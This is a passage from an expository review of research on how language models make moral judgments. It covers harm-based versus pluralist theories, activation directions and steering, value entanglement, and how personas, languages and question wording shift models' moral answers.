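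The study's results on knowledge are more useful for understanding the role of intention. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether B knew about the risk, could easily have found out, or had no access to the information. People's ratings of responsibility and fault barely changed. The models rated B as far less responsible when B had no access, and nearly every configuration was more sensitive to this than people were. The models were about as lenient when someone had wrongly told B that the behavior was safe. Without extended reasoning, models gave A the kidney in 37.4% of responses when B knew the risk and 12.6% when B had no access to the information.

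When the researchers changed what B knew, the models' ratings changed too. This is probably the clearest sign that an agent's state of mind affects recent models' judgments, because a person can't intend a harm they have no way of foreseeing. But the evidence concerns responsibility, not wrongness, and B harmed themselves rather than someone else.

### Whether models typecast

Moral typecasting predicts that someone seen as an agent will seem less able to suffer. A model that typecast Patient B as the agent of the illness should therefore rate B's suffering as milder than A's. The kidney study did not include a question about how much either patient would suffer. Most of the models gave the two patients an equal chance despite holding B responsible, but this does not rule out typecasting, because a model could rate B's suffering as milder and still favor a random draw.

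No published study seems to have tested typecasting in models' own judgments. Gray and Wegner surveyed people's perceptions of a robot, and typecasting is an assumption in Varshney's algebra.

The spilled coffee experiment would be easy to adapt to language models. Researchers could describe two colleagues, make one the leader of a protest or a fraud, and ask which felt more pain after the same accident. They would need new characters and accidents, and would have to swap the characters' names and the order in which they appear. Many models would probably answer "Can't decide" every time, because the story contains no evidence of who felt more pain. For models that give access to token probabilities, researchers could remove that option and measure how strongly the model favours one person. The preference was small even among people, so the test would need many stories.

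The reverse test would add suffering to a wrongdoer's history. Varshney suggests that people struggle to sympathize with villains even after learning about their trauma, but also that showing an enemy's suffering can make forgiveness possible. Researchers could add a sentence about an abusive childhood to a story about a fraud and check whether the model gives lower ratings for the culprit's intention and for the wrongness of the fraud. A comparison sentence should describe an equally unusual childhood without suffering. Otherwise, a milder verdict might only show that the model had learned to treat abuse as a mitigating circumstance, as many courts do, and not that it attributed less agency to the culprit.

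## Whether moral foundations are separate inside the model

Ratings don't show how a model arrived at them, so some researchers have looked for the foundations in the activations of open models. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and found a separate direction for each foundation. They describe the result as "computational support for pluralist theories of morality over single-dimension harm-based accounts", and few papers on language models take a side between the two theories so openly.

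### From labeled scenarios to a direction

Yu and colleagues started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes for the five original foundations. They had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, to reach over 200 scenarios for each foundation and another 200 or so about mere social norms. They ran each scenario through a model and recorded each layer's activations at the scenario's last token. To get a foundation's concept direction, they averaged the activations for its scenarios and subtracted the average for the social norm scenarios.

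Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose two purity scenarios produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two breaches of custom produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results, a calculation called a projection. A post with activations (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. A post with activations (1, 2) scores 2.2, so the first post looks more like a purity violation. The table shows three ways to change the first post's activations.

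| Change to the activations | Result | Score on the purity direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Add twice the direction (steering) | (5.2, 4.6) | 6.8 |
| Remove the part along the direction (ablation) | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |
| Remove it twice over (double ablation) | (−1.76, −4.68) | −4.8 |

Yu and colleagues tested their directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, keeping only posts with one label and high-confidence annotations. They gave the models only the text, without the labels. This was a sensible check because few Reddit posts resemble the vignettes, which are one-sentence stories that begin "You see". A direction that had captured only the vignettes' style should be useless on Reddit.

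### How clearly the foundations separate

The 14 models were the base and post-trained versions of seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher on its direction than the comparison posts did. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority stood out most clearly and loyalty least. Since base models have had no post-training, the distinctions probably come from ordinary text.

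Most of these gaps are small, though. A random post about loyalty typically scores higher than a random comparison post 56% of the time, and a post about authority does so 61% of the time. A direction that couldn't distinguish the posts would give 50%. Yu and colleagues also report each gap at the layer where it was largest, and picking the best of dozens of layers makes chance differences look bigger. The evidence that models encode loyalty separately is therefore weak.

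The subject of the comparison posts also matters. The paper describes them in one place as posts without the foundation's label and in another as examples of social norms. A direction that detected only whether a post was about morality could separate loyalty posts from posts about everyday customs, but not from posts about cruelty.

Yu and colleagues compared the five foundations in pairs. Roughly, care and purity were each distinct, while fairness, loyalty and authority were close together. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in every model. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they were only 0.07 standard deviations apart, while purity and authority were 0.82 apart. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups it with care.

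Purity's isolation is the hardest of these results for the harm account to explain. If a model treated impure acts as one more kind of harm, purity would presumably lie near care. The two were only 0.19 apart in the post-trained Qwen3 model, but in most of the other models purity was far from everything else. However, the care vignettes cover only cruelty to people and animals, so purity could be far from care and still count as perceived harm.

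Yu and colleagues are more cautious in their appendices. They warn against treating the distances between foundations as a direct test of whether moral foundations theory describes human morality. They also list as a limitation that it "remains unclear" how the structures they found relate to dyadic theory. If so, they can hardly claim, as they do in the introduction, that the structures support pluralism over dyadic theory.

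### What post-training changes

Post-training changed the pattern differently across model families. Fairness, loyalty and authority were closest together in the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Qwen3, where no two of these foundations were more than 0.29 apart. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards compliance. An assistant learns to follow instructions and serve its user, which could make respecting authority, being loyal and behaving normally less distinct from one another.

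Post-training can also change how the foundations rank. When Yu and colleagues broke the directions of Llama 3.1 8B into smaller parts, loyalty and fairness in the base model matched individual parts better than purity and authority did. In the post-trained version, care and purity matched best. Post-training therefore seems to rearrange distinctions the model already had, so a result from a base model may not carry over to the chatbot made from it.

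### Pushing a model along a direction

To test whether each foundation's direction affects a model's answers, Yu and colleagues added it to the activations at one layer while the model answered the MFQ-2. They used seven strengths between −20% and +20% of the activations' usual length, and computed the scores from the probabilities of the possible answers. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose almost linearly with the strength. Steering within this range barely damaged the models otherwise, with accuracy on a general knowledge test never falling by more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

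Both failures came from the post-trained Qwen3 model. Without steering, it got only 26% of the knowledge questions right, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The scoring method therefore probably doesn't work for that model.

The success rate is less impressive than it sounds. A small push to a smooth function often has a roughly proportional effect, and a combination passed if the effect was close enough to linear, and went the right way, at any tested layer. Even a random direction might pass at one of the layers. Also, a model that agrees more with the questionnaire's general statements after steering may not condemn the man with the chicken more harshly.

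For the harm account, the missing measurements are more important. Yu and colleagues scored each push only on the matching part of the questionnaire, so they report how the purity direction changed the purity score but not how it changed the care score. If every direction raised all five scores by the same amount, the 68 successes would look the same. Effects may well spread to other scores, as they did when Abdulhai and her co-authors used prompts to raise GPT-3's weight on fairness.

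In another steering experiment, Yu and colleagues pushed the models along the direction from authority to care and gave them a separate survey of values such as benevolence, tradition and conformity. The answers moved the way psychologists would predict in 64 of 84 cases (76%), but the models' political self-descriptions became more liberal in only 4 of 14. The researchers take the survey result as a sign that the directions capture real moral concepts, and they may well be right. The result also means that one push can change answers about many things at once.

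A direction that is easy to detect does not necessarily have much influence. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect in the base models, but in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the care score responded to steering nearly six times as strongly as the authority score.

### Breaking a direction into smaller features

One direction can mix several concepts. To separate them, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few simpler directions, called features. The autoencoder for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features but uses only 64 for any token. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognize.

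For each foundation, the researchers picked the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to the foundation's direction. They then ran 50,000 web documents through the model, collected the passages that activated each feature most, and had GPT-5.1 describe what each feature's passages had in common. Five people who knew moral foundations theory checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with these features moved the questionnaire scores more than steering with the foundation's whole direction.

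The paper's best-known example is that care splits into physical suffering and emotional distress. The evidence supports the physical suffering feature, which responded most to graphic accounts of suffering, including a passage about maggots eating rabbits alive. But the paper's table lists the feature cited for emotional distress under authority, as a response to organizational management. A neighboring feature responds to school shootings and other tragedies, so perhaps the researchers cited the wrong feature number. Either way, the split wouldn't count against the harm account, since physical and emotional suffering are both harm.

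Some of the other features have little to do with moral judgment. The examples below are from the same Llama model.

| Foundation | What the feature responds to | Example of a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Assistants and their titles | An assistant professor at a university |
| Fairness | The quality of studies and evidence | Advice on screening adults for obesity |
| Purity | Health, immunity and freedom from disease | How the body breaks down a drug |
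| Loyalty | No clear feature found | – |

Yu and colleagues think they found no loyalty features because their sample of documents was too small. For the other foundations, the table suggests that the directions capture subject matter at least as much as any reason for condemning an act. For example, an assistant professor's involvement is not a reason to condemn an act. Even the purity feature could be consistent with dyadic theory, since disease harms people.

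### Topics and grounds for condemnation

The directions were likely to pick up the scenarios' topics because of how the researchers made them. They sorted the scenarios by foundation before computing anything, so the method had to return one direction per foundation, whatever the model used to tell the groups apart. Their instructions to GPT-5 mini widened the differences between groups. For emotional harm, for example, the researchers asked for strangers and ruled out authority figures, close friends and conflicts between groups. If the authority scenarios are full of bosses and teachers, a direction could separate them from the care scenarios based only on who is present. The wording also differed in tone, with standard sentiment software rating the loyalty scenarios as the most positive and the authority scenarios as the most negative.

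*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) controlled for topic more carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences for each of six foundations, including liberty, and paired each with a neutral sentence of similar topic, length and grammar. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a simple classifier for each foundation to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones, using the activations of three base models from the OLMo family. Each classifier's weights also form a direction. All six classifiers were perfectly accurate at their best layer, but each was tested on only eight pairs.

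Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the smallest model, the foundations had an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammatical correctness, averaged 0.013 under the same procedure. So the foundations have distinct directions even with the topic held constant, but they also have something in common, unlike the non-moral concepts.

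This makes a difference in topic alone an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show why the model judges an act wrong. Desecrating a grave is physically different from hitting a child, so sentences describing the two acts will differ from their neutral partners in different ways, even if the model judges both acts wrong only because of the harm they do.

Other results from the same study make the foundations look less like natural divisions in the model. When software grouped the moral sentences by their activations, without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. Agreement was at most 0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The foundations can be found in the activations with the help of labels, but the activations don't group mainly by foundation.

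Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from 30 of the original vignettes. If a foundation has one direction in the model, the two sets of texts should give nearly the same one. The cosine between the two versions of each direction ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Reblitz-Richardson finds it somewhat reassuring that all were positive. But directions for different foundations, computed from the same set of texts, had an average cosine of about 0.41. By this measure, the direction computed for authority depends more on who wrote the examples than on authority, although the small number of vignettes must account for some of the mismatch.

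Moral dilemmas also suggest that the foundations are not the model's building blocks. In one dilemma, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. If the foundations were building blocks, the direction for such dilemmas should consist mostly of the directions for care and authority. On average, though, the two foundations involved explained only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for a pair of unrelated foundations. Much of the rest may come from the style of the stories.

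### One moral direction or several

Five years earlier, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) had reported a single moral direction in BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, they turned actions such as stealing, lying, loving and helping into questions ("Should I lie?") and found the direction along which BERT's activations varied most. It ran from things people should do to things they shouldn't, with "kill people" at the negative extreme. Positions along it correlated well with people's yes-or-no answers about similar actions, and the researchers used it to make another model, GPT-2, produce less toxic text.

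The result is weak evidence for a single source of morality, because the direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation between the actions, and no single direction stood out in a different language model. The researchers had also chosen clearly good, clearly bad and neutral actions, which made a scale from good to bad the most likely finding. Even a single scale would not show that harm alone decides where an act falls on it.

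The single direction and the separate foundations are compatible. Six directions at 75 degrees to one another share a common part, and in the OLMo model one axis accounted for 38% of their combined length, compared with 18% for random directions. Comparing good actions with bad ones brings out this common part, and the differences appear when types of wrongs are compared with each other. Reblitz-Richardson found that the choice of comparison also matters for non-moral concepts. Six such concepts had almost nothing in common when each was contrasted with its own matched sentences, but their directions' average cosine rose to 0.53, well above that of the moral foundations, when all six were contrasted with the same neutral sentences.

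The more interesting question for the harm account is what the moral foundations share. It could be perceived harm, a general sense of wrongness, or just emotional charge, since people tend to write about moral violations in emotional language. Reblitz-Richardson does not rule out emotional charge. The common part forms early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model apparently learned something general about moral text first, then separated the foundations slightly further.

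If the shared part were harm in the ordinary sense, care should be the foundation closest to the others. At a middle layer of the smallest OLMo model, care was instead the farthest from the others by a small margin, with an average cosine of 0.23. However, a clustering algorithm grouped the care and purity directions together at 10 of the 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable, whether people or sacred things, which is close to what a dyadic theorist would say. This pairing is hard to reconcile with the study by Yu and colleagues, in which purity was isolated, though the two studies used different models and comparison texts.

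Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, agree that simple classifiers can recover the foundations, and found that the classifiers do best in the middle layers of several mid-sized models. The activations there also predicted how wrong people thought the acts were. Karami and his colleagues report a hierarchy that fits moral foundations theory, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the division between individualizing and binding foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's negative result is weak evidence, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten chance of arising by luck. Karami and his colleagues also report that the dimensions for different foundations are at right angles. Their method, partial least squares correlation, guarantees this by design,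 so it isn't evidence that the model represents the foundations separately.

Even fully separate directions could feed a single estimate of harm. Suppose the first number in an activation records how badly someone is injured and the second how badly something is defiled. The two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. A later layer then computes

harm = (0.8 × injury) + (0.6 × defilement)

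and the verdict depends on nothing else. An assault with activations (5, 0) gets a harm of 4, and a desecration with (0, 5) gets a harm of 3. Every method in this section would find two foundations in this model, yet it judges only by the sum.

A moral pluralist could fairly object that the sum is a wrongness score, and that calling it harm assumes the conclusion. We can test this by asking the model who suffers and how much. If the sum estimates harm, the model should also use it to answer those questions. If the model uses the sum only to judge right and wrong, the pluralist's description is better.

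### When moral value leaks into grammar and prices

Overlap between two directions is just as hard to interpret. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral value separate from other kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about very good, neutral and very bad actions, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave grammar ratings of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a correct sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages.

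Price ratings showed the same problem. Many models rated an object as less valuable if it appeared in a sentence about a wrong, such as a clock on display while someone sells fake cancer drugs. The larger commercial models avoided the mistake with grammar, but some, including GPT-5.4 nano, still made it with prices. Bad grammar and cheap objects, in turn, had little effect on the moral ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, double ablation of the moral direction raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, so moral content had been interfering with the price ratings.

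Cho and colleagues found overlapping directions in base models as well as post-trained ones, which suggests that the overlap begins before post-training. They think the many uses of the word "good" contribute to it.

Grammar overlaps with morality in these models, yet bad grammar is not a kind of harm. An overlap between a model's purity and harm directions would therefore not be enough to show that the model condemns impurity as harm, as a dyadic theorist might claim. Pluralists face a similar problem if they steer a model toward purity and its verdicts change, because the steering may have changed how bad the model judges everything to be.

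### Removing harm to see what remains

A more direct experiment would suppress a harm direction while the model judges various acts, and check whether it still judges the impure ones wrong. The three made-up judges from earlier show what the results could look like. Judge A uses only harm, judge B adds a point for impurity, and judge C gives the same verdicts as B without using harm, then infers the harm from those verdicts. A and B both rate the two acts in the table 3 for harm. The table gives each judge's wrongness ratings before and after someone sets the harm to zero.

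| | Injury | Purity violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2.9, then 0.5 | 2.9, then 0.5 |
| Judge B | 2.9, then 0.5 | 3.9, then 1.5 |
| Judge C | 2.9, then 2.9 | 3.9, then 3.9 |

The experiment would therefore expose judge C, whose harm ratings alone fit the harm account perfectly.

No published study seems to have tested whether moral foundations are separate inside a language model. Cho and colleagues came closest, building a moral direction from 48 virtuous acts, such as smuggling water into a war zone, and 48 harmful ones, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. They had Qwen2.5 7B rate the morality of the 464 scenarios that Dillion and Gray had used with GPT-3.5. Double ablation of the direction lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and people's from 0.92 to as little as 0.68.

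The direction clearly affects this model's moral judgments, but the drop is weak evidence about harm, because a contrast between heroism and mass murder captures goodness in general as well as harm. Cho and colleagues also didn't report the results by type of act. They could probably do so without running anything new, since the 464 scenarios include some about purity, such as eating pizza off a dead body. If the ratings of cruel acts changed sharply while the ratings of purity violations stayed about the same, that would be evidence against the harm account for this model.

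A version designed for this question would need a better harm direction. Researchers could compute it from pairs of stories that differ only in whether someone suffers. Some pairs should describe accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a rockslide that either breaks a hiker's leg or misses him, because otherwise the direction might encode blame. Researchers would then have to confirm that suppressing the direction lowers the model's harm ratings for impure acts as well as for assaults, and that the model can still follow the story. Removing a random direction would show how much damage comes from the procedure itself. As the opposite test, they could remove a purity direction, which on the foundations account should weaken the verdict on the chicken but not the verdict on an assault.

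Either result could have another explanation. If verdicts on impure acts survived, the model might have kept a second copy of the harm information elsewhere. Cho and colleagues suspect that models may store moral information redundantly. They found that removing their direction once had no reliable effect, so they removed it twice. Doing so here would be a poor choice because it reverses the harm information instead of erasing it. If all the verdicts broke down together, the direction might have represented badness in general. Asking the model to rate harmless but unpleasant things, such as an ugly building or a bad meal, would help detect this. Those ratings should stay the same if the researchers removed only harm information.

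Reblitz-Richardson ran every experiment on one laptop, although larger models need more equipment. Outside researchers can run such experiments only on open models, so the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini would have to test those models themselves.

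## How far the answer depends on persona, culture and the form of the question

Most of the experiments so far ask a model questions without giving it a persona. In everyday use, a company can set up the same model as a Bible study companion or a legal assistant, and a user can ask it how people in Nigeria or Norway would see a family quarrel. If such instructions change which acts the model condemns, the claim that it judges by harm may be true only under some prompts.

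### Moral language for liberals and conservatives

Early models could already adapt their moral vocabulary to a political identity. Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, tested models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families on 3,000 short scenarios. Each prompt named a political identity (liberal or conservative) and a verdict (moral or immoral), and the model wrote a justification. Simmons then counted the words associated with each foundation, using three published word lists. The American political pattern predicts more individualizing words for liberal prompts and more binding words for conservative ones. The results matched this prediction in 49 of 60 comparisons, and the 11 exceptions were all small. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

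The prompt already contained the verdict, so the experiment shows little about how the models would have judged. A model that judges only by harm could still write an argument that appeals to sanctity.

### Default answers and political roles

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, instead asked models for opinions, using agreement statements like those in the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an "uncensored" version of the open model Vicuna. The models answered first with no role, then as a liberal or a conservative, and then as invented people whose biographies fitted one side's demographics, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa. The researchers pooled the models' answers and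 compared them with a survey of Americans published in 2009.

In a study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, models given no role agreed more than people did with statements about every moral foundation. They scored above human conservatives by a fairly even margin of 0.48 to 0.97 points on a six-point scale, and above human liberals by 1.7 points on purity. The researchers conclude that these default answers matched neither group, but the even margin means the models answered roughly like conservatives who agree a little more readily with everything. Telling the models to answer as a conservative reliably changed only their fairness score.

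The table, calculated from the differences in the paper, shows how much more strongly conservatives agreed with each kind of statement than liberals did. A negative number means liberals agreed more.

| Statements about | People | Models told only the ideology | Models given biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.57 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
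| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Care | −0.55 | 0.03 | −0.28 |

The models exaggerated the political gap on the binding foundations, especially when given biographies, and understated it on care and fairness. Care stayed close to its default level in every role. This is some evidence that the models portray everyone as concerned about harm and add or remove other concerns to suit the character. Another possible explanation is that agreement with the care statements, which mostly praise compassion, was already near the top of the scale.

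The default answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that models consider only harm unless someone tells them otherwise. *AI Psychometrics* likewise reports that earlier models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. Yet the 21 models that Kirgis tested on the vignettes were, on average, more lenient than people about violations of the same three foundations. The studies used different models, but the form of the questions probably explains part of the conflict, since it is easier to agree that people should avoid revolting acts than to condemn a particular person for one.

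### Characters without a political label

A political role all but specifies which foundations the model should stress, while other personas do not. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports questionnaire scores for many personas, averaged over all the models tested. Of three personas the researchers chose as examples because their effects were large, one raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and the third lowered most of the foundations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses the same measures, includes a sample persona who is a senior tour guide specializing in Himalayan flora.

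Both papers measure two kinds of variation. "Moral susceptibility" is how much a model's average answer to a question differs from one persona to the next. "Moral robustness" is how stable the answers are when the same persona gets the same question again. A model with low robustness may be giving noisy answers. One with high susceptibility and high robustness behaves more like a group of people with different, fairly settled opinions.

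### Asking for a Norwegian

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tried to move models toward the opinions of a real population. They gave six open models a Norwegian version of the questionnaire and compared the models' scores, which run from 6 to 36 for each foundation, with those of 1,282 Norwegians.

Three of the models failed the attention check, which 92% of the Norwegians passed. One of the three chose "5" for most questions, whatever they were about. All three still had averages close to the Norwegians', because the Norwegians' averages are also in the middle of the range. These models would have scored well in a study that only compared their averages with human ones.

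The models that passed had different default profiles. Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegians on each, and was close to them on the binding foundations. Qwen3-14B also scored higher than the Norwegians on care, but it scored 26.7 on purity, compared with their 20.0. Unlike Qwen's answers, Gemma's fit the idea of a default centered on care and fairness.

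Andersen and Dichas then gave each model a description of a character before asking the questions. One character cared most about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, and another about loyalty, institutions and tradition. They measured the effect by adding together the differences the characters made to the average binding score and the average individualizing score. The total was 32.6 points out of a possible 60 for Gemma, and about 20 for the two Qwen3 models that passed. That is a large change, but the descriptions nearly specified the answers.

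A more interesting character was an adult Norwegian whom a polling company had picked at random. The description mentioned no foundations. To measure how far a model was from the Norwegians, Andersen and Dichas used a squared distance that counts a gap as larger when people vary less. If care were the only foundation, for example, Gemma's distance would be its gap of 6.3 points divided by the Norwegians' standard deviation of 4.2, and then squared:

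(6.3 / 4.2)² = 2.25

The full measure covers all five foundations and allows for the correlations between them. Playing the Norwegian persona reduced this measure by 44% for Gemma, 62% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-8B.

These figures overstate the improvement because they measure squared distance. The distances themselves fell by about 25%, 38% and 52%. The description also gave the character a "moderate" moral outlook, which could pull high scores down toward the middle even in a model with no information about Norway. The order of the scale mattered about as much as the character did. When Andersen and Dichas used no character but reversed the scale, so that 1 was the high end, the squared distance fell by 48% for Gemma and 51% for Qwen3-14B. They couldn't tell which order represented a model more accurately, so they averaged the two where possible.

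Qwen3-8B was an extreme case. Without a persona, it had a 99% chance of passing the attention check with the usual scale and about a 30% chance with the reversed one. When it played the Norwegian, it passed about 98% of the time even with the reversed scale. Andersen and Dichas suggest that for some models the questionnaire measures nothing stable until the prompt assigns a persona. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether such a model's own answers depend on perceived harm alone.

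### Estimating what other countries value

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer survey questions. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex. GPT models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave 103,680 estimates, ten for each question. The researchers ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

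| | Direction of the models' errors |
|---|---|
| Care | Too high, particularly for Western countries |
| Authority | Too high for Western countries |
| Equality | Too low for most countries, particularly less Westernized ones |
| Purity | Too low for most countries, particularly less Westernized ones |
| Moral concern overall | Too high for countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and too low for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia |

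The estimates were furthest from the survey for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The language of the questions doesn't explain this. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, questioned the models in the local languages, and again found that the models underestimated non-Western moral concern. The models also underestimated it when the researchers used a rival theory, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, with data from 63 countries.

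The errors on care and purity are what one would expect if a model started from a harm-centered outlook and adjusted it too little for each country. The errors on authority and equality don't fit as well, because starting from harm doesn't obviously explain why a model would overestimate Americans' respect for authority. A simpler explanation is that the models learned mostly from Western text, some of it about what people in other countries believe. Part of the purity error could also come from the survey, since average purity scores may not be comparable between nations. People in some countries may also be more willing to agree with any survey statement, which would make their moral concern look higher overall.

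Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral evaluations in several languages with large international surveys. The evaluations varied with the language, but they didn't preserve the real differences between countries, and they matched the views of people in Western countries most closely. So a purity score from a model questioned in Arabic is poor evidence of what Arabic speakers think. If it differs from the model's scores in other languages, it may still be good evidence that the model has no single purity score.

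### Abstract principles and concrete cases

People who say in the abstract that purity matters also tend to condemn impure acts more severely. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was true of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In each conversation, the model completed the questionnaire and rated 68 of the vignettes, with either task first. The researchers ran 200 conversations per model, treated each conversation as a separate participant, and discarded invalid answers.

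They then used the questionnaire scores to predict the vignette ratings. Among people, the scores explain between 17% and 38% of the variation in ratings, depending on the foundation. For the models, they usually explained less than 8%, and at most about 10%. When a score did help to predict ratings, it was usually for a different foundation from the one the vignette violated. Claude, for example, rated every kind of violation more harshly, including cheating and cruelty, in conversations where its purity score was higher. Nunes and colleagues describe the mismatch between scores and ratings as hypocrisy.

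That conclusion is too strong. People differ in their values, so a survey of many people can show that those who value purity more also condemn impurity more. Two hundred conversations with one model differ mainly because the software picks tokens partly at random. If a model always valued purity at exactly 3 out of 5 and rated every impure act accordingly, it would be applying its principles perfectly. But its answers would vary only by chance, so its questionnaire scores would not predict its ratings. Claude's questionnaire answers were also not very consistent with one another, which would weaken any prediction.

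Personas would make a better test, because they produce real differences. If playing a character raises a model's purity score on the questionnaire, the model should also condemn the man with the frozen chicken more severely in that role. If only the questionnaire score rises, the model has probably learned what such a character says about morality without learning how the character would judge a case.

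Smaller changes in the form of a question also affect the answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes", even when the two versions of a question were logically the same. Such a model would seem lenient when asked whether eating the dog was wrong, but strict when asked whether it was acceptable. The order of the options had similar effects when models had to choose the worse of two acts.

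### Vignettes that supply the victim

The vignettes also leave the model less to judge, because they identify the agent and the patient for it. The sentence about the boy who chuckles at an amputee on the subway supplies an agent, a vulnerable patient and a reason to think the agent is being cruel. Someone on the train would see a crowded car, a boy looking at his phone and a man on crutches, and would have to work out whether the boy was laughing at anyone.

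The same is true of the other foundations. The story about the chicken describes little besides the defilement, so a model can hardly miss it. A model that distinguishes impure acts from cruel ones in such vignettes may still fail to detect either kind in a long message from a user. When Schröder and colleagues replaced a baby with a doll, they found that a familiar scene can lead a model to condemn an act that no longer has a victim.

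*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models pick out the relevant facts themselves. The study asked six models and a group of ordinary people to list the morally relevant features of a situation, give each a weight, explain why it mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Other people then read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

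The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. Four of the six models identified the relevant features better than ordinary people did, and the other two did about as well as people. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and gave fewer moral cues in their wording. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than ordinary people on these, and the other three models showed no clear difference from people.

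Kilov and colleagues report the results as coefficients, where 0 means that a model is as good as the human group. A coefficient β can be converted into the chance that raters prefer the model's answer to the human one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

Claude's coefficient for identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of winning fell from about 53% to 41%. The human answers were better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of several for each scenario but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the drop. Differences between the two sets of scenarios might explain some of it, as might differences between the raters, who were mostly North American in the first experiment and British in the second. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than ordinary people.

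The experiment measured how good the lists were, not whether they were mostly about harm. But Kilov and colleagues published the models' answers, and each model had to divide 100 points among the features it listed. Other researchers could label each feature as harm or something else and add up the points. This would show which features the models pick out when nobody has pointed out a victim. A rating from 0 to 4 can't show this. The scenarios were everyday dilemmas between people, so the results would probably be more informative about loyalty and fairness than about purity.

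### One default outlook or several

This variation has two possible interpretations. A model may have a default outlook centered on harm and imitate other outlooks when asked. Or it may have learned many outlooks from the people who wrote its training text, and any prompt, even one that names no character, selects one of them.

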